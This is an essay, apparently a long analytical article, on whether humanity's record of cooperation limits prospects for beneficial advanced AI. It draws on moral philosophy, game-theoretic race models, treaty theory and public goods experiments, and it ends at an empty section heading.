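# Does Humanity's Record on Cooperation Limit the Prospects for Beneficial Advanced AI?

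## What is the worry, and what would cooperation over AI have to achieve?

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including superintelligence, which would far surpass human ability. Their effects on the world will depend partly on alignment, the engineering problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. They will also depend on whether rival companies and governments can hold back from dangerous projects, and on what the people who gain from AI do for everyone else. Some pessimists about AI argue that humanity has cooperated badly over migration, rights and the sharing of wealth, and that there is little reason to expect better over AI.

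As of December 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models to the public. Chinese developers are some months behind but lead in models that anyone can download and run. Any agreement about advanced AI would therefore have to hold between companies competing for the same customers and between two rival governments.

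### The argument

The philosophers Savulescu and Persson make the fullest case for pessimism in *Unfit for the future* (2012), though they had dangers other than AI in mind. They argue that human morality took shape in groups of about 150 people, where people learned to care about relatives and neighbours and to feel guilty about harm they caused directly. This left them with little feeling for strangers or future generations, and with a weak sense of responsibility for damage to which millions contribute a little each. People with this morality now have nuclear weapons and an industrial economy that warms the planet.

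Five years later, in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu compared this psychology with humanity's record. Rich democracies profess the equal worth of all human beings, yet only a few had met the United Nations' decades-old target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. European Union law recognises animals as sentient and requires full regard for their welfare, yet European farms still breed and kill billions of them. In both cases Persson and Savulescu see a gap between official morality and what people do. They discuss migration mainly because they fear that future shortages of water and farmland, and the resulting flow of refugees to rich countries, could reverse the moral progress of the past two centuries.

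Other writers have made similar complaints when discussing AI. The economist Roubini (2024), in an essay on AI's potential, judged politics too dysfunctional to deal with even the most obvious threats, such as climate change and failing states that will produce more refugees. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (2025), a talk he gave in Beijing, the historian Harari said leading AI developers tell him they would prefer to go carefully and spend more on safety, but cannot trust their competitors to do the same. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further, citing wars and trade disputes as evidence that humanity has no consistent set of objectives to align an AI system with. Even if that is true, people can still cooperate, because they need only some overlap in their interests, which is much less than a single shared goal. A buyer and a seller, for example, want different prices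 but both gain from the sale.

None of these writers spells out the whole route from humanity's record to the prospects for AI. Joined together, their claims suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A beneficial outcome from advanced AI requires broad cooperation, both among those who build it and between them and everyone else.
2. Humanity has cooperated poorly over migration, rights and the distribution of wealth.
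3. A record of this kind predicts how people will behave when AI makes similar demands on them.
4. The prospects for a beneficial outcome are therefore poor.

There are three main replies. The first is that the record is better than pessimists claim. This holds if the philosophers Buchanan and Powell are right, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, to count the growth of moral outlooks that reject discrimination by race, nationality or even species as real progress. The second, made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that AI needs a different kind of cooperation, because states that understand the dangers of a race have their own reasons to avoid one. The third is that AI could itself supply what people lack for cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that it might help to monitor arms agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments.

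### Capacity and record

Predicting how well people will cooperate from how well they have cooperated confuses their record with their capacity. Their record is what they have done under the rules they happened to have, while their capacity is what they can do under good rules. A school class that chatters through every lesson with one teacher may work in silence for another, and anyone who had seen only the noisy lessons would misjudge the pupils.

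Buchanan and Powell break the pessimistic argument from human nature into four claims, which they call its pillars. These are that human nature shapes how far morality can progress, that human nature is a product of evolution, that evolution has heavily favoured moralities that put one's own group first, and that the resulting disposition strongly resists being changed by culture. Without the fourth claim, a poor record of cooperation is weak evidence that humans can't do much better, because changes in upbringing or institutions might improve it.

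In an earlier essay, to which Persson and Savulescu were replying, the same two philosophers compared group-centred morality to the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect chemical traces of a predator. On this view, human hostility to outsiders likewise develops where people meet disease, scarcity or violence between groups, and stays weak elsewhere. Safe and prosperous surroundings are recent and still rare, which would explain why humans have a poor record of cooperation without implying that they have little capacity for it.

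Persson and Savulescu think the comparison fails because the fleas respond to one stimulus and people respond to a great many. Nepotism thrives even in palaces, where nobody goes hungry, because power and status are scarce everywhere. A sense of threat also can't explain why people neglect future generations, who cannot threaten anyone. Persson and Savulescu grant that concern for outsiders has grown, especially since the Second World War, and they do not claim that it has a fixed limit. They hope that education, social reform and perhaps one day biomedical treatment will extend it.

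The two sides still disagree, in large part, about institutions. Buchanan and Powell hold that good institutions can get people to treat foreigners as equals whether or not they feel any sympathy for them. Persson and Savulescu answer that people in a democracy must first vote for those institutions, and that possible agreements on climate and poverty have gone unadopted at the United Nations for decades. This objection seems the best reason for taking the record seriously. If people behave well under good rules but seldom adopt them, they have the capacity to cooperate but benefit little from it. An optimist about AI has to explain how rivals would set up the rules, as well as how they would behave afterwards.

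### Kinds of cooperation problem

How hard it is to set up rules depends on the situation the parties are in. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has names for the main situations. *Cooperation* means making some sacrifice or taking some risk for a joint benefit, as when neighbours take turns clearing snow from a shared lane. *Coordination* means settling on one of several possible joint outcomes when each party's best choice depends on what the others do. For example, it hardly matters whether drivers keep to the left or the right, but once everyone keeps to one side, no driver gains by switching.

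In a *collective action problem*, each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could be. Savulescu and Persson give the example of village herdsmen who share a pasture. Each keeps grazing his cattle because other herds will eat any grass he spares, and eventually they ruin the pasture and starve. A *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, often creates the same problem. A street lamp lights the way home even for a family that refused to contribute, so every family has a reason to let the others pay.

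Two games from game theory distinguish cooperation problems that can look alike from outside. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does best by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, two shopkeepers in a small town may buy advertising that only draws customers from each other. Each does better by advertising, whether or not the other does, but both would be richer if neither advertised. In a *stag hunt*, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, so the obstacle is trust. Two employees may each be willing to complain to their manager together but not alone. A promise to each other may be enough for the employees, but it is not enough for the shopkeepers, because each of them would gain by breaking it.

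The shopkeepers therefore also have a *commitment problem*, the inability to make a believable promise because one will later have reason to break it. A customer who wants goods today and offers to pay next month has the same problem if no court would enforce the debt. The seller knows the customer will be tempted not to pay, and so refuses a sale that both wanted.

The herdsmen could be in either game. Savulescu and Persson write that a herdsman has reason to hold back only if he can trust enough of the others to do so, which sounds like a stag hunt. But they add that people are prone to free ride on the sacrifices of others, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Harari's developers could also be in either game. They need only reassurance if they would slow down once they trusted their rivals, but they need some means of enforcement if each would secretly press ahead while the others slowed.

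### What a beneficial outcome demands

A beneficial outcome here means a future in which people keep control or are otherwise safe, everyone's interests count, and the gains reach most people. Survival alone would not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. A disempowered humanity could remain alive and even prosperous. The loss need not begin with a disaster, since people could gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way of taking them back.

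*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) gives a detailed list of what this might involve. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wanted a list that people with very different politics could accept, so they asked how the arrival of superintelligence should shift whatever view a person already holds, rather than defending one ideal society. For example, someone who gives economic equality a weight *X* today should give it a new weight *f*(*X*) under the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. They hope *f* is a fairly simple rule that holds across many starting views. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from each starting point without specifying a destination. The resulting desiderata, or desirable features of policy, fall under four headings.

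Efficiency concerns the total benefit available to share. Under this heading, they ask for progress fast enough to benefit people alive today, for techniques that make superintelligence behave as intended, and for a path without excessive chaos. They also ask for "conditional stabilization", meaning that if only drastic measures could prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination, somebody must be able to take those measures in time. Their examples include intensive worldwide surveillance and a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. This condition is uncomfortable because it allows for concentrated power as a remedy when voluntary cooperation fails.

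Allocation concerns who gets what. They point out that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefits. They call this universal benefit. Another desideratum, "epsilon-magnanimity", is that a state made enormously rich by AI should give away at least a very small part of its income (mathematicians use the letter epsilon for a very small quantity). Just 0.1% might give everyone in the world an excellent life, so the vital thing would be that the state gave something. By their arithmetic, world output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 level, about six doublings, before 5% of it could pay every human being $40,000 a year. That would take about two hundred years at the past century's rate of growth per person, so the case depends on AI making growth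 far faster.

This weakens the complaint about foreign aid. Governments that fall well short of the 0.7% target still give something, and in a rich enough world that might be enough. But the aid would have to reach everyone, and the growth would have to happen.

Bostrom and colleagues also want continuity, meaning enough stability that wealth and power do not suddenly concentrate or change hands at random. Part of their reason is that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence. Most parties would do well to agree on sharing the gains while they are behind this veil of ignorance, much as householders buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. The incentive weakens as the likely winners become clearer, and by late 2026 a few companies already stand out.

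Under the heading of population, Bostrom and colleagues consider digital minds, AI systems that might be conscious or matter morally for some other reason. They argue that policy should prevent the mistreatment of these minds, which could happen unseen inside a processor and on a vast scale. It should also govern their creation, since anyone who could copy digital minds with voting rights at will could swamp an election. Under process, which covers how people make the decisions, they ask for wisdom and technical understanding, for rules that can adapt, and for the ability to act faster than treaties usually allow, or else to slow the technology until negotiations can catch up.

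They arrange these desiderata by subject, but most can also be grouped under three tasks that people would have to do for one another. *Restraint* means holding back from dangerous development, as the desiderata on safety and stabilisation require. It falls mainly on the few companies and states able to build frontier systems. Restraint also conflicts with the wish for quick progress, so a policy of restraint has to justify delaying the benefits. *Inclusion* means counting the interests of outsiders, whether foreigners who bear the risk without a vote on it or, possibly, digital minds. *Sharing* means spreading the gains. It creates a commitment problem, because a company that promises to give away part of a future fortune may have both a reason to keep it and the power to do so once the fortune arrives. The desiderata on process apply to all three tasks, because haste or poor judgement could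 spoil any of them.

Success at one task would not guarantee success at another. Two governments could agree to slow AI development together and later share the proceeds only with each other. The failures that pessimists cite over migration, rights and wealth are mostly failures of inclusion and sharing, and pessimists need a further argument to show that restraint will fail too.

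## Why might rivals race when all would prefer to hold back?

Restraint may fail even when two developers both understand the danger and would rather go slowly, because each can still have a good reason to hurry. The strength of that reason depends on how much a lead is worth, whether the rivals will meet again, and what each expects the other to do.

### Caution or speed

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between speed and caution. Caution means testing a system thoroughly and delaying its release if necessary. The table gives their payoffs, with A's listed first.

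| | B is cautious | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A goes fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is cautious, A gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and nothing by being cautious. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being cautious. *Against racing to AGI* attributes this ranking of the outcomes to people who want their own country to race. It rejects their view, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

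Real developers release one model after another, so each can punish the other later for going fast now. Call the payoff for going fast against a cautious rival *T* (for temptation), the payoff for mutual caution *R* (reward) and the payoff for mutual speed *P* (punishment). Suppose each developer stays cautious until the other goes fast, and from then on always goes fast itself. Let *δ* be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. Lasting caution is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). Betrayal brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*) altogether. Caution is at least as good as betrayal if

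*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the numbers in the table, the weight on the future must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If a lead becomes so valuable that *T* rises to 21, the weight must be at least 18/20, or 0.9. A developer may put a low weight on the future because it is impatient or because the contest may end. If each round has a 20% chance of being the last, the weight cannot exceed 0.8, which is enough for caution when *T* is 5 but not when it is 21.

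The temptation to race is greatest when winning would end the contest. If the first company to build superintelligence could shut its rivals out permanently, they could not punish it later, and the threat that had kept everyone cautious would disappear. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), note that very rapid progress could have much the same effect even without one decisive breakthrough. But they call a definite finishing line speculative. AI development might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies keep competing and can keep punishing one another.

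The next table describes a stag hunt between developers who fear that haste, even their own, could cause a disaster.

| | B is cautious | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A goes fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither developer would now give up mutual caution to race alone, but neither would slow down alone if both were racing. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 4*q* from caution and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so caution is better only if *q* is above 2/3. If each developer were only 60% sure that the other would be cautious, each would expect 2.4 from caution and 2.6 from racing, and both would race even though both would prefer mutual caution.

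### Which game are AI developers playing?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers to suggest that each company would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. The answers are weak evidence for this, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to speak well of pausing, since it gains when its rivals pause.

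*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for telling the games apart. Let winning the race be worth *W*, let a catastrophe cost *D*, and let *p* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes one. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and the payoff is zero. Building it while the other side pauses is therefore worse than a joint pause if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or in other words if

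*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The race is a stag hunt above this threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be ninety-nine times as bad.

The formula does not include how bad it is to lose to a rival, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does affect how much trust a developer needs. Suppose a race is even, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer in the post's model should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71% sure. A government that sees defeat as subjugation could easily be less sure than that.

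The model also assumes that the winner is equally likely to cause a catastrophe whether one side builds or both do, whereas people usually object to races because haste makes an accident more likely. A reader of the post pointed out that *W* could be enormous for the individuals in charge, who might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between two states in which one may be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they think it would matter little compared with falling behind, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are conditions where each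 state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and others where the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. People may well behave like that laggard, since Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, report a similar pattern among paired players.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest, though they think there is little room for one at present. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. Their argument depends on what governments believe about the risk, which may differ from one government to another.

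### How competition eats into safety

In a two-by-two table, a developer is either cautious or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets safety vary by degrees, and several later models build on it. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

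A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is large, the capability gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skimping on safety.

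Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

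*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams gamble and strong ones can be careful. If everyone knows everything, only the capability gap between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* minus the gap. It would rather lose if the leader's safety is no more than the gap divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so the leader chooses exactly that level of safety. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and its winning system has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

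Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually don't either, but they can when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks. Openness between rivals may therefore fail to calm a race.

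That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Each state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on the race's *decisiveness*, *m*, which measures how reliably a lead brings victory. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one, in which the higher score always wins.

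Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to determine who wins. When states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, above an *m* of about 6 in the example they plot. Otherwise, the race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. They also find that the danger grows if the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster, because each state then bears the whole burden of its own caution while its rival shares the benefit.

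Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This case fits the model, but the researchers chose their cases to illustrate it. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be.

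### Races in which rivals can respond

In the models so far, each side chooses its level of safety once. If developers can watch each other and react, information has another use, because a developer that knows its rival has slowed down can safely slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

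If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms race, because each would earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety research, whatever its rival did. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is unstable, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and restraint can last. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms face something like a stag hunt over a wide range of risk. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour restraint.

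Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for six months, until it releases its next model. With *g* at 0.5, a firm that raced during that time would gain a lead worth three months of work at full speed before its rival could react. At moderate levels of risk, firms will therefore hold back only if progress becomes visible soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

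In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end. Small improvements in monitoring can then do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

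Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a numerical illustration of a race among three companies. They start with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and try to build one that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each gets the full benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits how much computing power each uses for research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

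These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and fitted the model to them. In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Knowing how capable a rival is may tempt a company to cut corners, but sharing the capability itself removes the advantage it would gain by doing so. Gan adds that real companies publish late, keep some research private and inform foreign rivals.

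The number of companies also matters in the newer models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect that success would leave them worse off. Mergers would reduce this pressure, but they would also concentrate power, which conflicts with the wish to spread the gains of AI widely.

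### Agreements without an enforcer

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to provide public goods for themselves. Each member gets only a small part of the benefit from what he contributes, and nobody notices if he contributes nothing. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone, and everyone can see who is not contributing. Large groups therefore need compulsion, or rewards that only contributors receive, such as the insurance that some trade unions offer their members.

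No government can force countries to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving or breaking it. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out how many countries such a treaty can hold. Suppose five countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 4, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country would act alone, since it would lose 1. If two sign a treaty and both cut, each gets 6 in benefits at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 2. The three outsiders each get 6 at no cost. A third country would get only 9 − 4 = 5 by joining, so it stays out. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop cutting and both would get nothing. The treaty holds with two members and a total gain of 22 across the five countries, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

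Now suppose a cut costs the country making it 149 and is worth 1 to every country. A treaty among 150 countries can hold, because if one left, the remaining 149 would gain nothing by carrying on. But each member receives 150 at a cost of 149, a net gain of just 1. Treaties tend to attract wide membership where it adds least, because a treaty holds only if its members would really stop cooperating when someone cheats or leaves. When cooperation is very valuable, a country can leave knowing that the others would rather carry on without it.

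The same objection applies to the threat to go fast forever after one betrayal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two developers who had carried it out would both want to renegotiate and start again. Barrett shows that two players can still keep each other cautious with a milder threat, in which a player that cheats must make amends by cooperating while the other does not, for as long as it cheated. He also finds that a sense of legal duty helps little, because even countries that always keep the treaties they sign are not obliged to sign them.

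Economists disagree about how general the result is. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* draws a similar conclusion and cites a successful fur seal treaty with only four members. But Karp and Simon (2012) attribute the pessimism to the examples economists had chosen, and describe conditions under which large coalitions can last even when the gains are large.

For AI, Barrett's result is less discouraging about restraint than about sharing. Restraint requires only the few companies and states at the frontier to cooperate, and in his model two sufficiently patient players can always sustain full cooperation. A worldwide agreement on sharing, with costs for some of its members, would face the full problem he describes. But restraint may come to require more parties, because if the leaders slow down, others will catch up, and each newcomer will be better off outside the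 agreement.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected the best-known evidence against this kind of pessimism in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries. The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, had a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. This easily checked limit solved the problem of Savulescu and Persson's herdsmen.

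Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, which she called design principles. These arrangements had clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and rules that suited local conditions. Most users had a say in changing the rules, and the people who watched for cheating answered to the users. Penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. Users had easy ways to settle disputes, and the government respected their right to organise. Large systems were organised in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

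A handful of frontier developers who know one another could follow some of these principles. They could draw up their own rules and agree on small penalties for small breaches, which would be more believable than a threat to race for ever. But nobody can count another company's experiments the way a villager can count cows. Barrett adds that Ostrom's communities lived under governments that could step in. In one of Ostrom's cases, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, national law had already given the local cooperative authority over such matters. Companies in the same country also have a government that could step in, but there is no government above the United States and China.

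### Promises that a winner need not keep

Two sides may fail to agree even on a division that would suit them both if one of them will soon be strong enough to take more. The political scientist James Fearon made this point about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway because each hides or exaggerates its strength, or because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep to the settlement. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power make such promises hard to believe.

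Suppose two states share an income of 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war in either year would cost each side 10 and give the winner all the income from then on. The established power has a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 20 next year, because the rising state could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war and would accept no less. Both would be better off with a deal that gave the established power 140 over the two years, since the remaining 60 is more than the 50 that the rising state can expect from war now. But the deal requires the rising state to hand over 40 next year, when it will have no reason to give more than 20, so the established power attacks now.

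Advanced AI might shift power faster than any rising state has. Even if the leader in AI sincerely promised to share the gains or leave its rivals alone, the rivals would still have reason to race or to sabotage its project before it became too strong for anyone to hold it to its word. Even promises made in good faith can be hard to rely on. In 2018, OpenAI declared that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing and help that project. But only OpenAI could decide whether a rival met that description.

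Rivals could get around this problem by exchanging benefits as they go instead of promising them for later. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because each side can stop if the other does, at least until one of them no longer needs the exchange.

### Five conditions for cooperation

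Askell and colleagues summarize many of these considerations in five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. "High trust" means each developer expects the others to be cautious. "Shared upside" means developers benefit greatly if all are cautious, and "shared downside" means they do badly if all race. "Low exposure" means a developer loses little if it is cautious and its rival is not. "Low advantage" means a developer gains little by going fast while its rival is cautious.

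The stag hunt above shows how the last four conditions affect the first. In that game, a developer had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would be cautious before choosing caution itself. Raising the payoff for mutual caution from 4 to 5 lowers this threshold to one-half. Lowering the payoff for mutual speed by 1 has the same effect, as does raising the payoff for being cautious alone by 1 or lowering the payoff for going fast alone by 1. Policies can therefore make up for a lack of trust by changing what developers stand to gain or lose.

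Pressure from regulators, courts and customers may be why companies in other industries do not all race to the bottom on safety. A drug company, like an AI company, gains by reaching the market first, but it would be penalized for selling an unsafe drug. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker for AI companies because customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on people who are not customers, and a company cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe.

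They acknowledge that such a simple model leaves things out. Caution comes in degrees, and a company may spend too little on safety through misjudgement, without deciding to cheat. Rivals may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, and a punishment meant to protect the agreement could then destroy it. Rivals may also disagree about how great the danger is. A company that thinks the risk negligible sees a prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees a stag hunt, so the rival has good reason not to trust it.

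Most of these models also treat a company or a country as a single decision-maker with fixed payoffs. In practice, a government may change at the next election, and a company's staff may refuse to work on a project they consider reckless. To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they do not believe it. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect their rivals to behave selfishly have less reason to behave well.

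## How far does human cooperation reach in experiments and surveys?

Economists and psychologists often study cooperation by paying people to play games much like those in the previous section. Researchers can give similar people different rules, so the results help separate people's capacity for cooperation from their record.

### Paying to punish

The standard test is the public goods game. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes a version in which four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a joint project. Each token put in pays every player 0.4 tokens, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a player who puts in nothing while the other three put in everything ends up with 44.

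Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of this game and ten of a second version, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group each round. The table shows their average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
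| Same group, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group, punishment allowed | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New group each round, punishment allowed | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Selfish players would never punish in the last round, when it costs money and cannot influence anyone's later behaviour. If everyone were selfish, the threat of punishment would therefore be empty, and contributions would follow the same pattern in the second version as in the first. Instead, contributions jumped as soon as the rules allowed punishment, before anyone had been punished. Free riders evidently expected the others to be angry enough to pay to punish them.

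Without punishment, contributions can decay even if few people are selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decay to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than others. If everyone contributes 90% of the previous round's average, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 3.9 by the tenth round. Voluntary safety commitments among AI companies could erode in the same way if each company does slightly less than it thinks its rivals are doing.

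However, punishment does not raise contributions everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Without punishment, students in Boston contributed 9.3 tokens on average and students in Muscat 10.0. With punishment, the Boston average rose to 18.0 and the Muscat average was 9.9. The difference was that students in Muscat often punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, and students in Boston hardly ever did.

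Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely motive, since people who had just been punished tended to punish cooperators more in the next round. This kind of punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. The correlation suggests that private penalties work best where people already trust public enforcement, though it doesn't prove that good courts prevent revenge. This pattern is discouraging for cooperation between the United States and China, which have no public authority above them.

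### A shared catastrophe

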